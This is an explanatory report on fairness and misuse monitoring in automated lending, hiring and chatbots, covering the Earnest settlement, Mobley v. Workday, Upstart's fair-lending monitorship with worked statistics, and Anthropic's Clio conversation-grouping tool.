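|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Test for fair lending every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible staff complaint | Every model in use has a test result more recent than its last update |
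| Listing models | Record each model's algorithm, data, parameters, dates of use and test results | Staff can identify the exact model behind any past decision |
| Storing decisions | Keep each applicant's data, the prediction, how staff used it, the decision, the price and any repayment history | Analysts can repeat a comparison between groups from stored records |
| Knockout rules | Test them every year, list their conditions and dates of use, and name a person responsible | Every automatic refusal traces to a listed rule with a named owner |
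| Human overrides | Train underwriters, review their decisions every year and control changes to scores and prices | Nobody can save an override without giving a reason |
| Refusal notices | Use interpretable models and check that each reason is specific and accurate | The reasons on a notice match the factors that led to the refusal |
| Forbidden practices | Stop using college default rates, school rank and the green card rule, and never ask for access to social media accounts | Two applications that differ only in immigration status both reach full assessment |

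The test in the last row is useful because a model trained on years of automatic refusals could reproduce the green card rule even after the rule is deleted. The settlement therefore forbids Earnest from using or designing any model that does so.

Earnest must also have a written governance system that covers testing, internal controls and risk assessments, and that reflects current guidance and best practice. It must check that the data for developing and validating models comply with that system, and review its policies on those data every year. An oversight team with a named chair must supervise the testing and the records. Any employee must be able to report a concern about bias to this team without repercussions, and the team must have a process for responding.

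Earnest's written policies must also cover how it designs, monitors and updates its models, how it answers concerns, and who is accountable for documenting choices during development. One policy must deal specifically with model risk. The company must keep records of lending decisions, whether a model or a person made them, for at least four years.

Earnest had 180 days to review its compliance, another 90 to correct any faults and another 60 to report to the Attorney General, so the first report was due within 330 days. It must then file three annual reports. The Attorney General can also demand extra reports during those years, and raw data on Massachusetts customers. If Earnest hires outside reviewers, it must identify them to her office every six months for four years. If she suspects a breach, she must give Earnest ten days to respond before going to court.

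Metrey (2025) concludes in *No AI Law?* that lenders need to check every automated stage, including those before the final decision. This is right, because a fairness test of the risk score alone would leave out everyone a knockout rule had already rejected.

The settlement does not specify which measure of fairness Earnest must use or how large a difference between groups is too large. A company could meet the annual testing duty with a test too weak to find anything, so its product team has to choose a measure and a limit and write both down.

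The 2026 change to Regulation B would weaken a similar case today but probably not end it. The Attorney General alleged that using college default rates violated federal credit law and was also an unfair practice under state law, and the state claim does not depend on the Bureau's rule. Earnest may have to run more tests because of the rule, since the settlement includes "changes in regulatory guidance" among the events that can trigger a test.

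### Mobley v. Workday

In employment, Congress wrote the burdens of proof for the effects test (disparate impact) into the Civil Rights Act of 1991, so no agency can remove the test by rewriting a regulation. But an executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to stop using the test in enforcement, which leaves more cases to private plaintiffs. The most important private lawsuit about AI is *Mobley v. Workday*.

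Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use, in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and that every employer rejected him. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court thought automatic screening was plausible because some rejections came within an hour of his application or outside business hours.

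Mobley and the other plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff. If a firm has mostly hired young white men, the software may learn to prefer applicants who resemble them. A CV can reveal a person's race without stating it. Mobley's lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday disputes the claim about training and told Sellers that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" (*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

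Workday is the provider of the software, and the employers that use it are deployers. Federal employment laws cover employers and their agents, so Mobley had to show that Workday could be an agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that it could, because employers had allegedly handed its software their traditional job of rejecting applicants. The EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, had filed a brief supporting Mobley.

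Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet "is not participating in the determination of which employees to hire" (quoted in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review*, 2024). According to the law firm Proskauer, the court also reasoned that if vendors could never be agents, an employer could hand discriminatory screening to outside software and the software's maker would escape liability.

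Sellers warns that employers are still responsible for checking the tools they buy, even if the vendor advertises them as free of bias. Vendors can be liable too. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 Lin held that, under California law, Workday can be liable for its own conduct whether or not its customers are. She also held that the law can protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its California headquarters.

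The same June ruling let one plaintiff argue that the software screens out disabled people by picking up signs of illness, such as medical leave. Lin rejected two additions to the lawsuit because the plaintiffs did not have permission to make them. One was a claim of bias against Asian Americans, and the other was a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same tools on its own applicants. Dorrian's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that Lin had earlier dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, so the case now concerns disparate impact.

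The age claim has gone furthest. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join. Judge Lin reasoned that their claims all raised the same question, whether Workday's system disadvantaged older people. At that stage Mobley needed little more than plausible allegations. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

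Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not applicants, sue over disparate impact. Judge Lin disagreed in March 2026, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have sided with employers, so Workday has a real chance of winning the point later.

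### What the Workday case has not decided

None of these rulings found that Workday's software discriminates. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that when a company asks a judge to dismiss a claim, the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the existing age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The plaintiffs challenge three features, built by two companies, that each employer can switch on or off. Workday says there is no evidence that these features ever scored most of the 15,000 people.

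It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This proves little, because most applicants would be rejected or hear nothing whether or not the software was biased. The plaintiffs cite more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers, or about 13 applications for every offer.

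More seriously, Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from Workday contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. If that is correct, the plaintiffs still lack the statistical comparison central to an age claim. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

The plaintiffs also can't see Workday's own tests for bias. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protected the data, because Workday's lawyers had curated them and used the results. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but outsiders can't verify this. A company that keeps its tests privileged may protect itself in court, but it loses its best way to convince sceptical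 customers.

### Should the law judge a system by its outcomes?

Critics of disparate-impact liability think it punishes companies for treating everyone alike. The executive order of April 2025 argued that outcomes can differ between groups even when everyone has an equal opportunity, and that the fear of lawsuits pushes companies to balance their numbers by race. On this view, disparate-impact liability encourages the discrimination that the law exists to prevent. Vendors such as Workday also complain that they may be liable for decisions their customers made.

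Supporters focus on the applicant whom the lender or employer turned away, because an unnecessary barrier keeps her out of a loan or a job whatever its designer intended. NCLC argues that credit law exists to secure equal access. Supporters also think that intent is too hard to prove when software makes the decision. Rouzer quotes Odette Williamson of NCLC, who warns that lending discrimination can take "new and disguised" forms now that financial products use AI.

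Critics reasonably worry that lenders will adjust their numbers to achieve racial balance, but the effects test never made a racial gap in outcomes unlawful by itself, and a lender could narrow such a gap without treating anyone differently by race. When Earnest stopped using college default rates, for example, the change also applied to white applicants from colleges with high default rates.

Enforcement does not always follow the test closely. The Earnest settlement bans the use of college default rates without any finding on how well they predicted default or whether a fairer alternative would have done as well. Companies settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so a regulator can win a ban without proving that the practice was unjustified. This supports critics who say that a company can lose a useful variable because of a gap alone.

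More seriously, a law that prohibits only intentional discrimination gives companies a reason not to check for unequal outcomes. A lender that has never compared its approval rates for men and women can truthfully say that it did not know about the gap. Under the effects test, not knowing about the gap was not a defence.

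## Measuring fairness in a live product

A lender that wants to know whether it treats groups equally has to keep measuring, because its applicants, data and models keep changing. It chooses an outcome and the groups to compare, finds out or estimates who belongs to each group, calculates the gap in outcomes and compares it with a threshold. If the gap is too large, analysts look for the cause, change the model and measure again.

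Companies seldom let outsiders watch this process. Upstart, a US company whose AI models assess loan applicants for banks and investors, is an exception. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that lenders' use of education data made loans more expensive for people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed this but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. The firm and its statisticians published four reports between 2021 and 2024. The last, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), describes the changes Upstart made and those it refused to make.

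### Choosing outcomes and groups

Upstart's model predicts how likely each applicant is to default or to repay early. Pricing software turns the prediction into an interest rate, and the applicant gets an offer if that rate is within at least one lender's limit. A group could therefore do worse by getting fewer loans or by paying more for them.

In its second report, Relman Colfax measured approvals with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the reference group's. For interest rates it used the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average rates divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely rates vary across all applicants. If the averages were 24% and 22% and the standard deviation was 8 percentage points, the result would be 2 / 8 = 0.25. The firm treated results above 0.30 as large enough to investigate.

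The analysis counted only applicants who met at least one partner bank's minimum criteria, because the model never assessed the others. This is the right way to judge a model, but it can make a lending service look fairer than it is. If a bank's own rules or advertising had already screened out most Black applicants, the few who remained might do well. Relman checked the bank criteria for early 2021 and found that they hardly changed the mix of groups.

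Unlike either of these measures, an error-rate gap takes into account whether applicants would have repaid. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 10% of the men who would repay and 20% of the women who would repay. The gap is 10 percentage points. Researchers call the absence of this gap "equality of opportunity". A stricter standard, "equalised odds", also requires the lender to approve the same share of men and women who would default.

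Guidance from the ICO (2023), the UK's data protection regulator, uses loans to explain equality of opportunity and equalised odds, but it misstates what equalised odds adds. The extra condition it describes is about people who would repay but whom the lender wrongly expects to default, and equality of opportunity already covers them. The guidance is more useful when it warns that fairness measures can conflict and advises companies to record which one they chose and why.

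The ICO also warns that these measures usually compare one characteristic at a time. A lender could approve 40% of Black women, 60% of Black men, 60% of white women and 40% of white men. If the four groups were the same size, Black and white applicants would each have an approval rate of 50%, and so would women and men. Both ratios would be 1, even though the lender approved a third fewer Black women than Black men.

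### How certain the ratio is

If a lender approves 45% of women and 60% of men, the adverse impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The lender can rely on this ratio less when fewer people have applied.

The usual way to calculate the uncertainty uses the logarithm of the ratio. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from sample to sample, is:

√[(1 − p₁) / (n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂) / (n₂p₂)]

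Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. With 100 women and 1,000 men, the formula gives √(0.55 / 45 + 0.40 / 600) = 0.114. Dividing and multiplying 0.75 by e^(1.96 × 0.114), about 1.25, gives the lower and upper ends of a 95% interval. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true ratio in about 95 of 100 such samples.

| Women | Men | Ratio | 95% interval |
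|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 0.75 | 0.71 to 0.79 |

With an alarm line of 0.8, the larger sample shows fairly convincingly that the true ratio is too low. The smaller sample shows that women probably do worse, because the whole interval is below 1, but the true ratio could easily be above 0.8. If the true ratio were 0.85, a sample of this size would produce a ratio below 0.8 more than a quarter of the time. If the true ratio were 0.75, the sample would produce a ratio above 0.8, and so raise no alarm, about as often.

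A lender that waited until the entire interval fell below 0.8 would need roughly 1,200 women and 12,000 men to confirm a ratio of 0.75. Collecting that many decisions could take years for a small group. It is better to combine several months of decisions and to start investigating sooner, since a false alarm mostly takes up analysts' time. A written requirement should specify whether the alarm line applies to the calculated ratio or to the whole interval, because the smaller sample above fails one test and passes the other.

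The 0.8 threshold comes from the "four-fifths" rule of thumb that the US employment regulator developed for hiring. Relman used 0.90 for Upstart, arguing that engineers can change a credit model and measure the effect far more easily than an employer can replace a hiring test. It also required the gap to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap that large. A result below the threshold meant that the company should look for a fairer model, though it did not prove unlawful discrimination.

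The approval ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.90 in the first and third quarters of 2021 and again in early 2022. Women also had lower approval rates than men, but their ratio stayed above 0.90. None of the gaps in interest rates exceeded 0.30. The public reports leave out the exact ratios, so outsiders cannot calculate intervals like those above.

### Estimating who belongs to which group

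Upstart knew its applicants' dates of birth but had to estimate their race and sex. US lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages, where federal law requires it. Upstart estimated sex from first names and race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a demographic proxy that combines surname and address.

In a simplified example with two groups, suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.02% of all Black Americans and 0.005% of all white Americans. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 for Black people and 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.003 for white people, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.003), or about 73%. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is doubtful because relatives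 often live near each other. Relman did not test outcomes for Native American or multiracial applicants because the estimates were too unreliable.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested a version of the method that also uses first names against the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. About 74% of the people it labelled Black were Black, which the researchers describe as relatively high accuracy. But it correctly labelled only 65% of Black voters and labelled 32% of them white.

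Such errors can make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. Among the Black and white voters in the study, 77% of those labelled Black were Black, as were 11% of those labelled white. Suppose a lender with the same labelling errors approved 45% of Black applicants and 60% of white ones. The approval rate would be 0.77 × 45% + 0.23 × 60% = 48% for people labelled Black, and 0.11 × 45% + 0.89 × 60% = 58% for people labelled white. The ratio of the two rates would appear to be 0.83 instead of the true 0.75, so an alarm set to trigger below 0.8 would not go off.

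This calculation assumes that the labelling errors are unrelated to approvals. If they are related, the proxy can exaggerate a gap instead. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to typical car insurance premiums for their age, sex and postcode. By self-reported race, Black people's premiums averaged $2.66 a month more than white people's. Labelling errors unrelated to premiums would have shrunk the measured gap to $1.71, but the proxy put it at $3.42. The likely reason is that the proxy tends to label people by who lives around them, and premiums also depend on where people live. This effect is probably unusually strong in these data, because everyone of the same age and sex in a postcode had the same premium.

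Relman weighted applicants by probability instead of giving them fixed labels, so an applicant with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half a person in each group. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) explains why this method usually gives the wrong answer, even though it sounds fairer than fixed labels.

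For example, a lender might have two equally large sets of applicants. Each person has an 80% chance of being Black in the first set and a 20% chance in the second. Everyone else is white, and the true approval rates are again 45% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants. The lender approves 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 60% = 48% of the first set and 57% of the second. Weighting these rates by the race probabilities gives estimates of 0.8 × 48% + 0.2 × 57% = 49.8% for Black applicants and 55.2% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.90 instead of the true 0.75.

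The remedy is to measure how the approval rate changes with the probability that an applicant is Black. Here the rate rises from 48% to 57% as that probability falls from 80% to 20%. Extending this trend in a straight line to probabilities of 100% and 0% recovers the true rates of 45% and 60%. Regression does the same for thousands of applicants with different probabilities.

The correction works only if surname and address are unrelated to approval among people of the same race. Address often is related, because richer neighbourhoods have more creditworthy residents. Fisher and colleagues therefore suggest using surname alone and adjusting the estimates for applicants' incomes. In a partly simulated test on Los Angeles mortgage data from 2023, their approach cut the typical error in the Black-to-white ratio from 10.6 to 2.2 percentage points. If weighting had the same effect at Upstart,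 Black applicants' true ratios were lower than Relman calculated.

Better estimates of race would also help, though *STRATA* (2025) argues for reducing the errors that place minority applicants in the majority group rather than aiming for overall accuracy. A bank that also offers mortgages can run its proxy on mortgage applicants, whose race it already has on record, and see how far the measured gap is from the real one.

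### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A lender knows immediately whom it approved, so it can calculate the adverse impact ratio every month. Error rates depend on repayment, which takes time to observe and stays unknown for applicants it refused.

This missing information can make an error rate almost meaningless. Suppose 1,000 women apply, the lender approves 450 and 405 of them repay. The lender's records don't show how many of the 550 refused women would have repaid. If none would have, the lender approved every creditworthy woman, but if all would have, it approved only 405 of 955, or 42%.

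One partial remedy is to lend to a small random sample of the people the model rejects. If the lender approves 50 of the 550 refused women and 30 repay, it can estimate that about 60% of the 550, or 330, would have repaid. The approval rate for creditworthy women is then 405 / (405 + 330) = 55%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 62%. The other 20 loans go bad, which harms the borrowers as well as the lender, so the loans should be small. Lenders can also use early missed payments as a warning of default, or buy credit bureau data on whether refused applicants repaid loans from other companies, though people who found a loan elsewhere may be better risks than those who didn't.

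Upstart's data had the same gap. Its model learned only from people whom earlier versions had approved and who had accepted a loan. Relman Colfax's third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), points out that if an earlier version had wrongly treated good borrowers as bad risks, tests of a new version would not reveal the error.

### Drift and repeated checks

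When a ratio falls from one quarter to the next, the applicants, the model or its data may have changed. A lender can narrow down the cause by rerunning a fixed set of old applications through the live system at regular intervals. If the results stay the same, the new applicants are probably different. If the results change, engineers should look for an update to the system or a fault in the incoming data.

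As with complaints, frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If a lender that treats everyone equally tests fresh data every month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring much stronger evidence at each check reduces this risk, but real problems take longer to find.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve the problem with a method related to the betting test for volunteered reports. The lender has a record of every decision, so it doesn't have to guess how willing each group is to complain. The gambler again starts with $1, but now bets on pairs of decisions, one about a man and one about a woman. After each pair, the gambler's fortune changes as follows:

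new fortune = old fortune × (1 + λ(a − b))

Here, a is 1 if the lender approves the man and 0 if it refuses him, b is the same for the woman, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.2, the fortune grows by 20% when the lender approves only the man and shrinks by 20% when it approves only the woman. Otherwise it stays the same. If the approval rates are equal, the chance that the fortune ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the lender checks it.

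If the lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, it approves only the man in 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of pairs and only the woman in 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%. The fortune grows by about 2% per pair on average and reaches $20 after roughly 150 pairs. The full method again adjusts the bet as results come in, and can bet on either group doing worse.

Few lenders would want an alarm for a tiny gap, so the test can allow a tolerance, say 5 percentage points, by subtracting 0.05 from a − b before each bet. The gambler then plays two games, one for each direction, and the test raises an alarm when the fortune in either game reaches $40, which keeps the same limit on false alarms. In the example, the alarm takes about 370 pairs because the gap exceeds the tolerance by only 10 points.

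Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. The betting test nearly always detected unfairness soonest at a given false alarm rate. Uncorrected repeated tests were occasionally faster, but only with a false alarm rate above 50%. The betting test also stayed within its false alarm limit when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through. It may miss a brief gap, so a lender should still check recent months separately.

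Outside auditors can use similar methods without the lender's records. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes an auditor who sends test cases to a deployed model one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Some systems reveal a score as well as a decision, but testing the scores only approximates testing the decisions, because two groups can have different average scores and the same approval rate.

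### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Once a lender has confirmed a gap, it has to find the cause. Relman first checked whether any of Upstart's inputs served mainly as a proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, and found no evidence that any did. Several inputs could predict whether someone was at least 62, but they also seemed to predict repayment for other reasons. Upstart limits how much such inputs reveal about age. One way a lender might do this is to treat every account older than ten years as exactly ten years old. Relman could not rule out that the model combined harmless inputs in a way that closely tracked race.

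The gap for Black applicants therefore had no single obvious cause, so Relman searched for a different model. Its software tried many combinations of Upstart's existing inputs, leaving some out each time, and adjusted the settings that control how the model learns. It then retrained the model and measured its accuracy and gaps. A replacement could not create a significant new gap for another group, significantly worsen an existing one, or be meaningfully less accurate for any group.

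Relman also needed a limit on how much accuracy an alternative model could lose. Upstart measured its model's errors on five separate portions of its data and took the average. Relman calculated from the variation between portions that this average had a standard error of 10 points, so a new test would give a result within 10 points of the average about 68% of the time. Relman accepted any alternative whose average error was no more than 10 points higher than that of Upstart's model, reasoning that Upstart already tolerated that much uncertainty in its own model.

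Two alternatives from the search show what was at stake:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Within Relman's limit | Yes | No |
| Change in loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models raised the ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every group to at least 0.90. The profit estimates assume that Upstart's original model predicted borrowers' behaviour perfectly, which it certainly did not, so they may overstate the cost. Upstart would earn more under either model because it collects a fee for each accepted loan. The banks and investors that fund the loans would bear the losses, and Upstart depends on keeping them.

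Model 2 predicted defaults as well as the original did. Its extra error presumably came from predicting early repayment less accurately. Early repayment reduces investors' profit but does not indicate that borrowers are struggling, so there was little evidence that the model would push people into loans they could not afford. Model 4 made fewer false predictions of default but missed more people who defaulted.

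Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced the original model before the analysis was finished. Relman never checked whether Model 2 was less accurate for some groups. It advised Upstart to repeat the search with each update, which is the only approach likely to keep up with a model that changes so often.

### How much accuracy a lender should give up

Upstart adopted nearly all of Relman's other recommendations, including the 0.90 line, but rejected the limit on lost accuracy. It said Relman's approach would compromise its models unacceptably.

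Upstart has a good statistical objection to Relman's method. Upstart compares two models on the same portions of data, so a portion that is hard to predict counts equally against both. Suppose one model has errors of 80, 100 and 120 on three portions, and another has errors of 83, 103 and 123. The second model is worse on every portion, but Relman's method could treat the two as equivalent because their error ranges overlap almost completely.

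Relman replied that a consistent difference can still be too small to matter to the business. Relman trained simplified versions of the original model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same years, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the original's. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better on two of five portions of those loans. This suggests that a lender may lose less accuracy in practice than its tests indicate. But the 2019 result covers a single quarter, and Relman had used later data, including those loans, to choose the alternative's inputs.

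The bigger weakness of Relman's limit is that it depends on how the company tests its model. With five portions of data the limit was 10 points, but with the 15 or more that Upstart normally used it would have been about 5, which Relman thought was probably too strict. Model 2 passed at both limits, but only just at the lower one. A lender with less data would have more uncertain results and so could give up more accuracy, which makes little business sense.

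Engineers tune the original model to be as accurate as possible, so a fairer alternative will usually score slightly lower. A company that follows Upstart's standard and accepts no measurable loss of accuracy will rarely adopt one, and Relman warned that its testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart says its approach can substantially reduce gaps, but Relman did not verify this. The company also planned to use its newest search technique mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80, citing the cost.

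A lender could better decide how much accuracy to give up for a fairer model by looking at the losses it already ignores. Upstart typically updated its model only if the error fell by at least 1 point, because smaller gains did not justify the cost. It would therefore struggle to argue that a loss of less than 1 point was too much to accept for a fairer model. Other lenders might tolerate a 5% drop in a measure of accuracy before they rebuild a model, and could apply the same limit here. A lender should write down its limit before it sees the alternative models.

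No court has ruled on the disagreement. Relman based its standard on the effects test, which the CFPB no longer applies under federal credit law. The CFPB's *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2024* carries a notice that its fair lending work has since "shifted significantly". The disagreement still matters for mortgages and in states whose laws cover unintended effects.

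### Measuring fairness in chatbots

Chatbots seldom produce an outcome as clear as an approved loan. A long answer may be better or worse than a short one, and a refusal can protect one user but fail another. Rao and colleagues describe methods for monitoring deployed AI systems as "nascent and scattered", and this is especially true of methods for monitoring fairness in conversation.

Some language models make clear decisions. In the simulated hiring rounds of *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, the model either shortlisted an applicant or did not, so an employer using such a tool could calculate an ordinary adverse impact ratio. For most other uses, the company has to choose a task and define what counts as a good answer. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, success meant the user named a relevant condition. In the October 2026 test of election answers, it meant correct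 and current information about how to vote. Analysts could then compare success rates between older and younger patients, or between questions in English and Spanish.

When most answers are correct, the adverse impact ratio can be misleading, and it makes more sense to compare error rates. Suppose a chatbot gets 14% of voting questions wrong in English and 21% wrong in Spanish. The ratio of correct answers is 0.79 / 0.86 = 0.92, which would pass even Relman's stricter threshold. But Spanish speakers get wrong answers 50% more often, and any of those answers could keep someone from voting.

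A common shortcut is to send a chatbot the same request under different names and compare the answers. Chatbots often answer the same question differently, so the test also needs pairs of requests with the same name as a control. If reviewers find a meaningful difference in 12% of pairs with different names and in 11% of pairs with the same name, changing the name accounts for only about one percentage point. Reviewers should also record which name gets the worse answer, because differences that favor each name may cancel out.

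Name tests also leave out how people use the product. In the medical trial, the models did well when they received the full scenario, but people using them did badly. If one group tends to describe symptoms less fully, or is less likely to follow a correct suggestion, a test that changes only the name on a complete description will miss the resulting gap. A company needs to study real conversations or run trials with people from the groups it wants to compare.

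Real conversations are harder to interpret because groups ask about different things. Imagine a chatbot that answers 95% of cooking questions and 80% of legal questions well, whoever asks. If women ask equal numbers of each, they get good answers 87.5% of the time. If 80% of men's questions are about cooking and the rest are legal, men get good answers 92% of the time. Comparing each topic separately shows that the chatbot treats women and men alike. The overall gap is still useful to know, because improving the legal answers would help women more.

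## Detecting and answering misuse and unexpected use

A provider that studies real conversations to compare groups of users also learns what people use its product for. Some uses hurt other people, some may hurt the user, and many are harmless but unplanned. The provider has to look at what its users do to tell these apart.

### How a provider learns what people do

| Method | What it finds | What it misses | Cost in privacy |
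|---|---|---|---|
| Automated classifiers | Known kinds of misuse, in any conversation they scan | New kinds of misuse | Software scans everyone's messages |
| Account-level review | Repeated or coordinated misuse | People who divide their activity among several products | Staff may read a suspect's conversations |
| User reports | Harm that somebody notices and reports | Harm that the user doesn't notice or mind | Low, though a report may include a private conversation |
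| Grouping of conversations | Common uses, including ones nobody predicted | Rare uses, even very dangerous ones | Software summarises many people's conversations, and the summaries may leak details |

A classifier is a model that scores messages or conversations for signs of a particular misuse. It can block an answer before the user sees it, but its makers have to know in advance what to look for. Staff who review a whole account can notice a pattern across conversations that each look harmless. User reports add cases that the other methods missed, but people who misuse a product rarely report themselves, and the victim of a fake image may never have used the product that made it.

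Anthropic built a tool for the fourth method to study how people use Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by naming the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers.
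3. It discards any group that contains too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another check removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. The software arranges the groups in levels, so an analyst can go from "Writing assistance" to "Assistance writing a dark comedy".

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a large provider can't easily claim that it is too expensive to find out how people use its product.

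Anthropic tells users that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses an individual's behaviour. Those promises apply when Anthropic uses Clio to study general patterns. When it uses Clio to look for misuse, it leaves out the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. If a group looks suspicious, designated staff may read conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged for breaking its rules.

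Those safety searches found abuse that no single conversation would have revealed. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but the accounts were working together, so Anthropic removed them. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected problems after releasing a model that could operate a computer, and in the run-up to the 2024 US elections. Most of the election activity it removed was ordinary campaign work, which its policy prohibits.

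Clio cannot reliably find isolated cases of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It also cannot establish what a user intends or what happens after the conversation ends. Anthropic leaves some business customers out of the analysis, including trusted organisations whose contracts prevent it from keeping their data. If people misuse a chatbot run by one of those customers, that customer may be the only company able to notice.

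In August 2026 Anthropic described a pilot in which three outside research groups used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford researchers found that over half of the conversations in their sample involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. Such unexpected use breaks no rule, but it makes a wrong answer about law or money more serious.

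Some groups in the pilot showed violations of Anthropic's policies, and the company passed this combined data to its safeguards team. It let the researchers see most of the violations but altered or removed the groups that described how users got around its safeguards, which made up less than 5% of each study. Anthropic also warned that the results depend heavily on how a researcher words a question, and that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

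Grouping conversations still leaves a privacy risk. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history in up to 65% of the invented patient chats they targeted. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. Auditors from Imperial College London later failed to identify any user in the pilot, but Annamalai and colleagues object that the auditors did not consider an attacker like theirs.

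### Why a good classifier flags mostly innocent people

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a particular misuse, and a classifier catches 95% of these conversations but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, 100 involve the misuse, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged conversations, or 0.9%, involve the misuse.

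In general, if p is the share of conversations that involve misuse, d the share of misuse that the classifier catches and f the share of innocent conversations that it flags, then:

share of flags that are correct = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

When p is tiny, f has to be tiny too, or the false alarms will swamp the real cases. A provider can reduce f by demanding stronger evidence before the classifier flags anything, but the classifier then misses more misuse. These invented settings show the trade-off for the same million conversations:

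| Misuse caught | Innocent conversations flagged | Real cases among flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 33% |

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

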